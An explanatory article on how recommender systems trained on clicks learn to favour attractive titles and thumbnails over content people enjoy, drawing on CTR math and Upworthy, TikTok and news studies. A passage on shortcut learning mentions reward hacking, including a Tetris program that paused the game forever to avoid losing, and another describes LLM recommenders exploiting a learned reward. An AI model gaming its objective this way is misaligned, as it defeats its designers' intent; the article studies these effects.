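# Why recommenders trained on clicks favour attractive titles and thumbnails over what people enjoy

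## What does a recommender learn from, and what does a person see before clicking?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order. The items may be news articles, videos, posts or goods for sale, and often the person has not searched for anything specific. News sites use recommenders to arrange their pages, YouTube and TikTok use them to choose what a viewer sees next, and Amazon uses them to suggest products.

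Most recommenders learn from records of what people did before, and clicks are the most plentiful of those records. A person decides whether to click after seeing a title, a picture and perhaps a few other details, and finds out what the article or video is like only afterwards. Clicks therefore largely record how people reacted to titles and pictures, and an item can get many clicks but please few of the people who clicked. Producers (the publishers, video creators and sellers who make the items and choose their titles and images) can take this into account.

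### From candidate to log entry

A large service has too many items to examine closely on each visit, so it first narrows them to a set of candidates. The social network X says its For You feed takes candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a much larger pool of posts by everyone else. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in various ways, and a weighted combination of those predictions becomes the post's score. The service shows the user the highest-scoring posts.

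Each appearance of an item on someone's screen is an impression. Services set their own rules for what counts. YouTube counts an impression when at least half of a video's thumbnail, the small still image that represents it, is visible for more than one second. The click-through rate, or CTR, is the share of impressions that end in a click, and it is usually low. According to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*, half of all channels and videos on the site have a CTR between 2% and 10%.

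The service records whatever the person does. In *EB-NeRD*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024) released more than 37 million such records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, covering over a million readers across six weeks. An "impression" in their data is a reader's view of a page with all the articles on it, whereas YouTube would count each thumbnail separately. Their sample entry, for user 44038 at 06:41 on a February day, lists the articles in view, the one the reader clicked, the time the reader then spent on it (8 seconds) and how far down the reader scrolled (41%). Kruse and colleagues shuffled the list of articles in view before releasing the data, so a model trained on it cannot use the list's order to infer which headline was at the top of the page.

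The log entry then becomes training data. The clicked article gets the label 1, and the articles the reader passed over get the label 0. A model fitted to these labels produces the next ranking, people respond to it, and their responses are added to the log. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a feedback loop between users, data and model. The loop can run quickly. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) describes the content feed of the Czech company Seznam.cz, which serves millions of people a day. Its model trains on fresh data every five minutes and fills the endless feed twenty items at a time.

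The log records people's reactions only to items the system chose to display, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the data are observational, not experimental. If a reader never clicked an article, it may never have been shown to them.

### Predicting the click

CTR prediction estimates the probability that a given person will click a given item. *Deep Learning for Click-Through Rate Estimation*, a 2021 survey, illustrates the data with a small shopping log. In one row, a student in Los Angeles is shown a T-shirt and clicks it, so the label is 1. In another, the same student is shown a mobile phone and doesn't click, so the label is 0. From many such rows, the model learns which combinations of person and item tend to lead to a click.

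Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, set out the training step, which in simpler notation is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(u,\,i,\,y)\, \in\, D} l\big(s_{\theta}(u,i),\; y\big)$$

Here *u* and *i* are the features of a user and an item. The function *s* turns them into a score, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The label *y* is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and *D* is the whole log of labelled examples. The loss *l* measures how far the score is from the label. Training searches for the values of θ that minimize the total loss over *D*.

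The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model gives a click the probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p* when the person clicks and −ln(1 − *p*) when the person does not. When *p* is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 for a click and about 2.30 for no click, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over many similar impressions, the total loss is smallest when the prediction equals the share that ended in clicks. If 8 in every 100 people of a certain kind click items of a certain kind, the best prediction is 0.08.

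This objective is still used at industrial scale. *MSN* (2026), a paper on enlarging the models behind commercial recommenders, defines its task as estimating the probability of a click from historical logs, with the same cross-entropy loss. Competitions have also judged recommenders by clicks. The 2024 challenge of the main academic conference on recommender systems asked teams to rank Ekstra Bladet's articles from most to least likely to be clicked.

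The formula doesn't include anything that happened after the click. The log records a 1 both for a reader who left in annoyance after three seconds and for one who finished the article and sent it to a friend. In *Robust Recommender System*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) count accidental clicks as natural noise in the data, along with gifts bought to suit someone else's taste. Accidental clicks are probably spread fairly evenly across items, but a misleading title repeatedly draws unearned clicks to the same item.

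Live services often rank by more than the predicted click. Seznam.cz combines predicted CTR with predicted time spent on the item, and X, as described above, weighs several kinds of engagement. The gap between clicking and enjoying affects a ranking most when the predicted click is the entire score, but it can still have an effect when the click is one of several signals.

### Exposure features and content features

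Wang and colleagues divide an item's features into exposure features *e*, which a person can see before clicking, and content features *t*, which the person encounters only after clicking. They write the item as *i* = (*e*, *t*).

On a news site, the headline is an exposure feature and the text of the article is a content feature. Ekstra Bladet's headlines average 6.6 words and its articles about 363. For a video, the thumbnail is an exposure feature, and the footage and sound are content features. In an online shop, the photograph of a shirt in a list of results is an exposure feature, and the detailed description on the product page is a content feature. The buyer can't feel the cloth until the parcel arrives.

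Both groups of features may be available to the software when it scores an item, but a person deciding whether to click has only the first group.

Some features are hard to classify. The name of the source is an exposure feature wherever the site shows it before the click, but it also gives a reader who knows the newspaper some idea of what its articles are like. Wang and colleagues note that a video's uploader and category can influence a click, but they group both with the item's other features rather than its exposure features. A video's running time is also hard to classify. Many sites print it on the thumbnail, but unlike a title, it can't change unless the producer changes the video.

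Wang and colleagues note that a cover image may also be a frame from the video. The same picture is then both an exposure feature and content. Feeds that play videos automatically make the two even harder to separate, because the viewer gets the first seconds of content together with the caption. In one of their two experiments, which used TikTok data, Wang and colleagues treated the caption as the exposure feature and the audio and video as content, and they counted any interaction, including watching, as a click. That split is workable, but it fits a short-video feed less well than it fits a page of headlines.

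Exposure features can still be useful evidence. A headline that states plainly what an article is about helps the right readers find it, and a recommender that ignored headlines would lose that benefit.

### What people do after clicking

Post-click feedback is what a person does or says after clicking. The service infers implicit feedback from behaviour, such as how long a reader stayed, how far they scrolled or whether a viewer reached the end. Blahut and colleagues track the bounce rate, the share of clicks after which the person leaves as soon as the article appears. Explicit feedback includes a thumbs-up, a star rating or an answer to a survey.

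To judge whether a click went well, researchers have to turn these signals into a yes-or-no test, and a click that passes is called a satisfied click. For articles from Adresseavisen, a Norwegian newspaper, Wang and colleagues counted a click as satisfied if the reader stayed for more than 30 seconds. For TikTok, the viewer had to give a thumbs-up, save the video as a favourite or watch it to the end. Both tests can misjudge clicks. A short report may satisfy a reader in fifteen seconds, and an irritated reader may spend a minute looking for a fact promised in the headline.

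Post-click feedback is also much scarcer than click data, partly because only clicked impressions can produce it. At a CTR of 5%, a thousand impressions yield a thousand labels for the click model (1 for a click, 0 for no click), but at most fifty records of what happened after a click.

Explicit feedback is even scarcer. Wang and colleagues report that many users are reluctant to leave any after a click, and Kruse and colleagues note that explicit ratings are rare on news platforms. The ratings that people do leave are also unrepresentative. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier survey that compared people's ratings of randomly chosen items with their ratings of items they had picked. People tended to pick items they liked, and they were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or bad. A service can therefore choose between reading time, which is available for nearly every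 click but hard to interpret, and stated opinions, which are clearer but come from few people.

### Clickbait

Clickbait here means an item whose exposure features attract clicks but whose content disappoints the people who clicked. The term describes a mismatch between the two groups of features, so nobody can identify clickbait from the title alone. YouTube (2024) used a similar idea when it announced stricter enforcement against "egregious clickbait", where a title or thumbnail promises something the video does not deliver. One of its examples was a video titled "the president resigned!" that never deals with a resignation. YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* add the case of a thumbnail showing a celebrity who has nothing to do with the video.

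In *Te Ahorré Un Click*, Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025) found no agreed definition of clickbait in the research literature. They proposed that a headline is clickbait if it deliberately withholds information to make readers curious, whether or not the article disappoints them. By that definition, a headline inviting Argentines to find out the day's unofficial dollar rate is clickbait, even though the article gives the rate as promised.

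Their definition is practical because annotators can apply it without judging the quality of the article. Three people used it to label 3,500 Spanish-language news tweets and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.825, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Earlier studies that asked annotators for a yes or a no had reported values between 0.36 and 0.73. For a recommender, though, the dollar headline is a much smaller problem than the invented resignation, because a reader who clicks the dollar headline gets what it offered.

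An attractive title can also be accurate. Mordecki and colleagues cite a headline about a crocodile that ate two sharks on an Australian beach, with video. Many people will want to click it, and the article contains what the headline describes. Blahut and colleagues found at Seznam.cz that people sometimes go on to read articles even when the titles are worded as clickbait. YouTube therefore advises creators that a thumbnail is probably clickbait if its click-through rate is high but the average viewer soon stops watching and the video gets fewer impressions than expected.

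The attribute shortcut is a rule that a model learns, whereas clickbait is a property of an item. The model ranks items by their exposure features because those features predict clicks, although they do not reliably predict enjoyment. The shortcut differs from position bias, the tendency of people to click whatever is near the top of a list, because position depends on where the service places an item and not on how the item looks. It also differs from popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to keep showing items that are already popular, because a new item with no clicks can still have an attractive title.

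## Why does a model trained on clicks come to favour attractive titles and thumbnails?

Relying on attributes such as the title and thumbnail is correct when the task is to predict clicks. People click before they reach the content, so the content can affect their decision only through what they already see or believe. A model that predicts these decisions well will rely on the same things.

### What the best click predictor uses

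Let *b* stand for the person's prior beliefs about an item, meaning everything they think about it apart from what is on the screen. A newspaper's reputation, the memory of a creator's last video and a friend's recommendation all belong to *b*. If the person decides from the exposure features *e* and the beliefs *b*, without access to the content *t*, then

$$P(\text{click} \mid u, e, t, b) = P(\text{click} \mid u, e, b)$$

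Statisticians call this conditional independence. If people with the same features *u* and the same beliefs see the same title and picture, the same share of them will click whether the article is excellent or empty. The equation assumes that people can't see the content before they click, so for a feed that plays videos automatically, *e* has to include the opening seconds.

Headline tests show how much click rates can vary when the content stays the same. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomized tests that showed visitors different headlines for the same article. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) cites two headlines for an article about a superhero's mental illness, one with a click-through rate of 1.20% and the other with 0.27%. Jung and An chose this pair to illustrate a mistake by other models, so the gap may not be typical.

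Jung and An also further trained a language model on the click records of earlier Upworthy tests, then gave it only the headlines from later ones. In 2,892 pairs with the same article and image, it picked the headline with the higher CTR 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was easier because the CTRs in each pair were statistically clearly different. When the model had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it succeeded 46.1% of the time.

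Cross-entropy training moves a model's predictions towards the true click probabilities. Under the equation above, those probabilities don't depend on the content *t* once *u*, *e* and *b* are known, so adding *t* as an input can't lower the expected loss. The largest possible reduction is the conditional mutual information between the click and *t*, given the other inputs, which is zero here.

A real model has no direct record of what people believe. If it has only *u*, *e* and *t*, its best prediction is

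$$P(\text{click} \mid u, e, t) = \sum_{b} P(\text{click} \mid u, e, b)\; P(b \mid u, e, t)$$

The sum runs over the beliefs a person might hold. Content appears only in the last factor, where it helps the model estimate what the person believes. If the model has an article's text but not the newspaper's name, the writing style may identify a paper that readers trust, and so help the model predict clicks by people who haven't read the article. Similarly, a model without access to thumbnails may be able to infer from the footage what a thumbnail probably shows.

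Some designers build recommenders on the assumption that readers typically decide what to click by the title. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) describes a news recommender that predicts clicks by comparing a reader's interests with the candidate article's title.

More data or a larger model doesn't remove the shortcut, because both make the ranking by attractiveness more accurate. A longer log brings the estimates closer to the true click probabilities, and a larger model can represent finer differences between titles.

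### Two videos

In an invented example, people click video A on 20% of its impressions, and 15% of those who click enjoy it. People click video B on 8% of its impressions, and 80% of those who click enjoy it. Per 1,000 impressions, A gets 200 clicks, 30 of them from people who enjoy the video, while B gets 80 clicks, 64 of them from people who enjoy it.

The best click predictor gives A a probability of 0.20 and B a probability of 0.08, so it ranks A first. If only satisfied clicks were labelled 1, the same model with the same loss would predict 0.03 for A and 0.064 for B and rank B first. Both models' probabilities are correct for the labels they were trained on. Giving the click model the full footage of both videos wouldn't change its ranking, even if it could detect that A is dull, because the 200 people who clicked A did so before they found that out.

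Now suppose the service gives each video a share of the next round's impressions equal to its share of the clicks in the last round. If A's current share is *s*, its next share is

$$s' = \frac{0.20\,s}{0.20\,s + 0.08\,(1 - s)}$$

The ratio of A's impressions to B's grows by a factor of 0.20/0.08, or 2.5, in every round.

| Round | A's share of impressions | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Satisfied clicks per 1,000 impressions |
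|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 140 | 47 |
| 1 | 71% | 166 | 40 |
| 2 | 86% | 183 | 35 |
| 3 | 94% | 193 | 32 |

Over three rounds, total clicks rise by more than a third while satisfied clicks fall by almost a third, so a team that watched only the CTR would think the service was improving.

A gains only because of the rule for sharing out impressions, not because of the model's weights, since the model's predictions stay at 0.20 and 0.08 throughout. If the service always showed the video with the highest prediction, A would immediately get every impression. Reserving some impressions for less-clicked videos would slow A's rise.

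Retraining can also widen the gap between A's and B's scores, depending on where the 0 labels come from. If they come from real impressions that people passed over, showing A more often adds clicks and non-clicks in the same proportion. The estimate for A stays at 0.20, and the estimate for B becomes less precise as B is shown less. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues instead paired each click with a random item that the user had never interacted with. An item's score then depends on how many clicks it has collected, and therefore on how often the service has shown it. A's lead in clicks grows from 2.5 to 1 in the first round to 6.25 to 1 in the second, although nobody's reaction to either video has changed. The recommender in *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* largely avoids this problem because it takes its negative examples from articles that appeared alongside the clicked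 one.

Wang and colleagues argue that when a model learns from clicks on disappointing items, each round of training makes the next recommendations worse. The example shows how this could happen, but they worked with fixed logs and didn't measure the effect.

### Why hiding the title is not enough

An engineer might try to prevent the shortcut by withholding titles and thumbnails from the model. But many recommenders also learn parameters for each item, usually including an embedding (a list of numbers representing the item) and sometimes a bias term (a single number added to the item's score for every user).

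A model with only a bias term β for each item predicts a click with probability σ(β), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training sets this probability to the item's CTR, so β is ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.39 for video A and ln(0.08/0.92) ≈ −2.44 for video B. The model ranks A first even though it has no information about titles or thumbnails. A's thumbnail influenced the clicks in the log, and the bias term captures its average effect. An embedding can capture more detail, for example that a certain thumbnail attracts football fans but few other people.

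Jung and An put this property to use in one version of their model. They wanted to measure the appeal of a headline separately from the appeal of its article, so they modelled the click rate as

$$r_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

Here α is one number for each article *i*, and ℓ is the model's score for headline *j*. Because several headlines shared an article, α could represent what they had in common, and ℓ had to account for the differences. In an ordinary recommender, most items have only one title and one thumbnail, so the same parameters capture the appeal of both the title and the subject, and the two cannot be separated using the click log.

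Hiding the title therefore works best on new items, which have no click history, and the benefit fades as clicks arrive. Hiding it also removes useful information about what an item is. A model trained only on content features gave slightly worse recommendations in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons.

Removing features can reduce other kinds of misleading correlation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Self-supervised Recommendation* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from job recommendation, in which people with four or six years' experience respond well to full-time jobs but people with five or seven years' experience do not. One year more or less is unlikely to have reversed their preferences, and Lin and colleagues attribute such patterns to how the data were collected. They say that models using only user and item identities can avoid some of these features. The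 effect of an attractive title is harder to avoid because the title does cause clicks, and those clicks remain in the log after the title is removed from the model's inputs.

### The part of a score that is the same for everyone

A click model's score can combine how readily the user clicks on anything, how much the item attracts people in general, and how well the item matches the user. The user's general readiness to click can dominate the predictions. *Breaker* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that chose promotional messages for a single slot on a page at Meituan, a Chinese online-services company. The most important message feature ranked seventh among all features, and adding message features reduced the log loss by only 0.00005.

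That is also a shortcut, but it involves the user rather than the title. If a person's readiness to click adds the same amount to every item's score, it can't change the order in which that person sees the items. The order depends on each item's general appeal and its match with the user, even where these do little to make the predictions more accurate. The tiny improvement at Meituan may also reflect how few messages there were to choose from.

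When a system optimizes a score directly, the general appeal of items can become the main influence on what it recommends. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend a product by generating its identifier, in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries recommendations and adjusts to earn a higher reward. The reward was the score that a second, fixed model gave the recommended product, based on the histories of many shoppers.

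Li and colleagues split the reward *r* for user *u* and item *i* into an item mean *m* and a residual ε:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

The item mean is the product's average score across many users' histories, and the residual is how far this user's score is from that average. The team used Amazon data on beauty products and sports goods, and counted how many different products the trained recommender ranked first across all test users.

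Before reinforcement learning, the recommender put 1,317 different beauty products and 840 different sports products in first place. Training on the full score reduced these counts to 837 for beauty and 169 for sports. Training on the item mean alone left 32 beauty products for 15,750 test users and 15 sports products for 19,679 test users. Training on the residual alone gave 1,830 beauty products and 699 sports products. The fixed scoring model could still distinguish between users, since it put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them itself.

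The size of the effect depended on how products were identified. Those figures come from identifiers built from tokens that describe the product's content. When each product had a single token of its own, training on the item mean left 346 and 130 products. Li and colleagues don't claim to know how much of the original loss of variety came from the item mean.

Their experiment used offline data and didn't examine titles or photographs. It is relevant to the attribute shortcut because a bias term that has absorbed an item's attractiveness is also the same for every user. A system rewarded with such a score can do well by showing everyone the few items whose titles and thumbnails appeal to the most people.

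Li and colleagues propose subtracting the item mean, which restores variety but doesn't identify the items people enjoy. The mean combines everything that raises a product's score for users in general, which could include good quality as well as a flattering photograph. Subtracting it would remove video A's general advantage in clicks over video B without showing that more people enjoy B. The item mean also isn't simply a measure of popularity, since its squared correlation with the logarithm of a product's interaction count was 0.38 for beauty products and 0.67 for sports goods.

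### How this differs from other shortcut learning

The term "shortcut" comes from work on a broader problem in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For instance, an image classifier may identify cows by the grass they usually stand on and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Another system detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize each hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

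Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain opportunities for shortcuts. A well-chosen test can expose a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows, because it mislabels a cow on a beach. But when a recommender predicts that people will click on a misleading, attractive thumbnail, the prediction is correct. Testing it on new videos and new viewers would not reveal the problem if the label was still the click. Researchers need a different label, such as the satisfied click.

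Geirhos and colleagues describe a closer parallel, reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. One program meant to learn Tetris paused the game so that it could never lose. They also describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the model could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. A recommender that isn't given titles can learn which items attract clicks even without such clues, because each item's own parameters can store its click history.

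De Leon-Martinez and Kveton (2026), in *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces*, studied pages made up of several rows that users can swipe. They found that a model could fit the clicks well without giving a realistic picture of which items people examined. The study was about browsing, not enjoyment, but it is another case where a model predicted clicks accurately without capturing something else about users.

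### The label, the model's structure and the training process

The explanation so far is that the model favours attractive titles because its training label is clicks, and clicks depend on how attractive the title is. The model's structure or the training process could also be responsible. If so, engineers might be able to fix the problem while still training on clicks.

Wang and colleagues emphasize the model's structure, though they also blame the click objective. A conventional model merges exposure and content features into a single representation of the item, then predicts the click from it. They argue that this representation has to emphasize exposure features and neglect content in order to fit clicks that the exposure features alone attracted. They therefore add a direct path from the exposure features to the score, so that the item representation can retain more information about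 content.

This change may affect how well a model represents content, and the extra path did improve their recommendations somewhat. But it can't change the click probabilities the model is supposed to predict. A perfectly trained model would give video A 0.20 and video B 0.08 with or without the path. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the extra path still favours attractive items, so their counterfactual recommendation method then subtracts part of the score.

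Jung and An provide some evidence that what a model is trained to predict matters more than how it is built. When they asked a language model with 8 billion parameters which headline it would click, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After they fine-tuned the same model on clicks in four different ways, its accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 87.4%. A much simpler classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, also trained on clicks, reached 69.4%. A fine-tuned model with only 0.6 billion parameters beat every larger model that they had prompted without fine-tuning. Very different models can therefore learn which headlines attract clicks when trained on clicks. However, each comparison kept the article fixed, so the experiment can't show how far these models would neglect content.

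The remaining possible cause is gradient training, the usual training method, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. It tends to favour features that are easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic and image data in which several features could each predict the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simplest feature and ignored the others. A headline of six or seven words is probably easier to learn from than an article of several hundred, so a recommender could come to rely on titles in the same way.

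Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of shortcut in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Some are part of the best possible predictor for the training data, while others appear only because of how training works, even though a model could do without them.

To study shortcuts that come from training alone, Puli and colleagues gave a linear model 300 input numbers per example. One number always matched the label, in both the training and test data. Another, on a scale ten times larger, matched it 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. The rest were noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

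Puli and colleagues trace this result to the margin, a measure of how decisively a model classifies an example. Gradient training on such data tends towards the smallest weights that achieve a given minimum margin. The large-scale input needed only a small weight, and the model classified the exceptions by memorizing their noise. Loss functions that encourage similar margins for all examples reduced the problem.

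In click training, by contrast, even the best possible predictor uses the shortcut. Once the model has the exposure features and people's beliefs, content doesn't help it predict clicks. A training method that stopped the model from using unnecessary features would still leave it relying on titles and thumbnails. The parallel isn't exact, because Puli and colleagues assume a feature that completely determines the label, and no headline determines every click.

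Training can still affect how much a model relies on titles and thumbnails. For example, where content indicates a source's reputation, a model might neglect it in favour of the simpler title and predict even clicks less accurately than it could. Engineers have some control over which features a model uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that each combined two pictures, and changed which picture a network relied on by changing its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Networks also don't always rely on what they learn first. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), some image networks learn colour first but end up relying on shape.

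Making the model larger may not help. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites earlier work in which larger models relied more on misleading features when those features carried more signal than the intended ones. In a click log, titles and thumbnails usually carry more signal than content. But these experiments on training used images, text and synthetic data, so they don't show how much training adds to a recommender's reliance on titles and thumbnails.

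### When disappointment affects later clicks

The derivation treats each click separately, but people remember. A viewer whom one video has disappointed may avoid the next video from the same channel. If *n* counts the items a person has met from one source, the beliefs change according to some rule *g*:

$$b_{n+1} = g(b_n, e_n, t_n)$$

An item's content can't influence the click on that item, but it can influence later clicks on items from the same source. A click log from people who know the sources well therefore contains some information about what they enjoy.

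Videos A and B show how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose each channel releases another video with an equally attractive thumbnail, and the service shows it to the same 1,000 people. Assume that people who didn't click last time don't click now, and that people who enjoyed the last video click again. If every disappointed viewer stays away, A's channel gets 30 clicks and B's gets 64. The CTR now ranks the channels correctly because it equals the earlier rate of satisfied clicks.

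If viewers' memories are weaker, the correction may not be enough. If a fraction *d* of the disappointed viewers stay away, A's channel gets 200 − 170*d* clicks and B's gets 80 − 16*d*. B's channel gets more clicks only when *d* is above about 0.78. If half the disappointed viewers stay away, A's channel still gets 115 clicks to B's 72.

Distrust only discourages clicks if people notice the source, remember it and see it again. This is more likely on the home page of a newspaper they read every day than in a feed that mixes videos from thousands of unfamiliar channels. The model must also track the source or the person's history with it to detect the change in their behaviour.

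People disappointed by what they clicked may blame the service instead of the source. Wang and colleagues argue that such clicks damage users' trust in the recommender itself, although they don't measure trust. A person who stops using the service produces no more impressions, so the clicks it loses never appear in the log as zeros. If a disappointed person stays but clicks less, the zeros count against items shown later, and the video that caused the disappointment keeps its label of 1.

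## What is the evidence that clicks and enjoyment diverge and that models follow the clicks?

The example of videos A and B assumed that the video with more clicks would please fewer of the people who clicked it. Researchers have looked for this pattern in click logs, headline experiments and surveys. There is less evidence that trained models then rank such items too high, and much of it comes from tests that Wang and colleagues ran on stored logs.

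### How many clicks end well

Wang and colleagues applied the satisfied-click tests described earlier to two public datasets, one of TikTok videos and the other, Adressa, of articles from Adresseavisen.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Clicks | Satisfied clicks | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 18,855 | 34,756 | 1,493,532 | 589,008 | 39% |
| Adressa | 31,123 | 4,895 | 1,437,540 | 998,612 | 69% |

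About 61% of TikTok clicks therefore failed the test. Wang and colleagues describe such clicks as ending in dislikes, but they counted only signs of approval. A viewer who watches most of a cooking video, gets the recipe and moves on counts the same as one who leaves after a second. Some of the failed clicks must have come from contented viewers, but it isn't known how many.

The newspaper's higher figure doesn't mean its readers were happier than TikTok's viewers. Readers passed the test by staying on a page for more than 30 seconds, which is easier than finishing a video or saving it. The TikTok "clicks" also include watching a video, which may not involve a decision if the video starts by itself.

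Clickbait is a property of individual items, so the share of satisfied clicks for each item is more informative than the overall share. Wang and colleagues found that more than 60% of the TikTok videos had a like/click ratio below 0.5, and took this as a sign that disappointing clicks are widespread. But with an overall ratio of 0.39, most videos would fall below 0.5 even if all of them were equally good. The ratios also vary by chance, because the average video had only 43 clicks. With that many clicks, a video with a true ratio of 0.39 would usually show a ratio between 0.25 and 0.54.

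Clicks mislead a recommender in the way the example describes only if some items with high click-through rates have lower like/click ratios than items that people click less often. Checking this requires a record of impressions, but the published totals cover clicks and satisfied clicks, not the times someone saw an item and didn't click it. The totals show that many clicks lead to no sign of approval, but not that attractive titles are the reason.

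### The same article under different headlines

An experiment can isolate the effect of a title by changing the title and keeping the article fixed. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025), Upworthy's founders had an early success when they changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...", and the video attracted 17 million views. This is weak evidence for the effect of the new caption, because nobody knows how many views the old one would have brought. Upworthy's randomized tests allow a proper comparison.

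*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the records of 32,487 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. For each article, Upworthy's staff prepared several "packages", each combining a headline with an image. The website randomly assigned every visit to one package and recorded whether the visitor clicked it. It ran only one test at a time, so tests could not interfere with each other. The archive contains 538 million assignments and 8.2 million clicks, a rate of about 1.5%.

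Some packages appeared near the bottom of the page, where many visitors never saw them. This lowers the recorded click rates but shouldn't favour one headline over another. The archive also lacks the image files, which is a bigger limitation. Researchers can tell whether two packages shared an image, but not what it showed, so the archive is more useful for studying headlines than thumbnails.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive in *Negativity drives online news consumption* to estimate how emotional words in headlines affect click rates. After removing tests with only one headline, they had 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, then fitted a regression that gave each story its own baseline click rate. This kept a subject's popularity from distorting the estimated effect of the wording.

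In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate (CTR) by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average CTR of 1.39%, where 10,000 impressions bring 139 clicks, one more negative word would add about three clicks. Words associated with sadness also raised the CTR, while words associated with joy or fear lowered it. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear to raise it.

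Rewriting a whole headline can have a larger effect than adding one word. Robertson and colleagues list four headlines for a story in which a child answers questions about cartoons. All four contain a negative word, such as "heartbreaking" or "troubling", yet their click-through rates range from 0.66% to 1.10%. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because the average headline in the data received only about 52 clicks.

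Upworthy randomized which headline a visitor saw, but editors chose the words. Headlines containing "wrong" or "awful" may differ from the others in ways the regression doesn't capture, for example by being more specific. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that rewording a headline changes clicks than that negativity causes the change.

In an *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported that 7,004 of the tests, 22% of the archive, had probably not been properly randomized. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a cache (a store of ready-made pages) seems to have served one package at a time, so the packages in a test may have reached visitors at different hours. This would mix the effect of the headline with that of the time of day. Matias and colleagues advise researchers to leave these tests out of causal analyses. The data that Robertson and colleagues used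 a year earlier cover the affected months.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the negative-word and positive-word results from the same data. They then replaced the word counts with two large language models' judgments of each headline's tone. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive headlines no longer attracted fewer.

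The effect may not carry over to other publishers. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 field experiments on headlines with five experiments on 8,369 people. It reports that the effects of negative tone vary widely and depend on what the reader is trying to do. This variation matters less for a recommender, because a model trained on a site's clicks can learn whichever wording attracts clicks on that site.

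All these field experiments measured clicks, so they don't show whether the people who clicked were disappointed. Robertson and colleagues say their results "make no claims regarding the subjective experience of readers".

A headline can also change who clicks. A vague headline may draw in readers with no interest in the subject, while a precise one may attract fewer readers, most of whom enjoy the article. The same article would then have a different ratio of likes to clicks under each headline.

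Headlines in the archive drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which is at least consistent with readers being disappointed. In the regression by Robertson and colleagues, the odds of a click fell by about 27% for each standard deviation increase in the site's age at publication, a far larger effect than that of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the headline style worked best while it was new. Readers learning to distrust such headlines could also explain the decline, as could changes in the audience or the page layout.

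Search engine researchers had studied this problem before Upworthy's tests. Wang and colleagues note that people's tendency to click attractive items is also called attractiveness bias or caption bias, and they cite two early papers on it. *Beyond Position Bias*, by Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010), examined attractive search results as a source of bias in click data. *On Caption Bias in Interleaving Experiments*, by Hofmann, Behr and Radlinski (2012), addressed the same bias in interleaving, a common way of comparing search engines.

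In an interleaving experiment, a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list and credits each click to the method that supplied the result. If one method supplies results with more enticing captions, it can win without finding better pages. Engineers who choose between two recommenders by their click-through rates face the same risk.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can measure whether people enjoyed an item after clicking it, which click data leaves out. *Between Clicks and Satisfaction* (Lu, Zhang and Ma, 2018), a study of online news reading, describes it as very common for someone to click an item, read it and find that it was not what they wanted.

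In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* (2019), participants stated their interest in various topics, then read lists of news of differing quality on a mobile device. They reported how good they thought each item was and how much they liked it. They liked low-quality news less. This supports one part of the attribute-shortcut argument, that the content people find after clicking affects their enjoyment.

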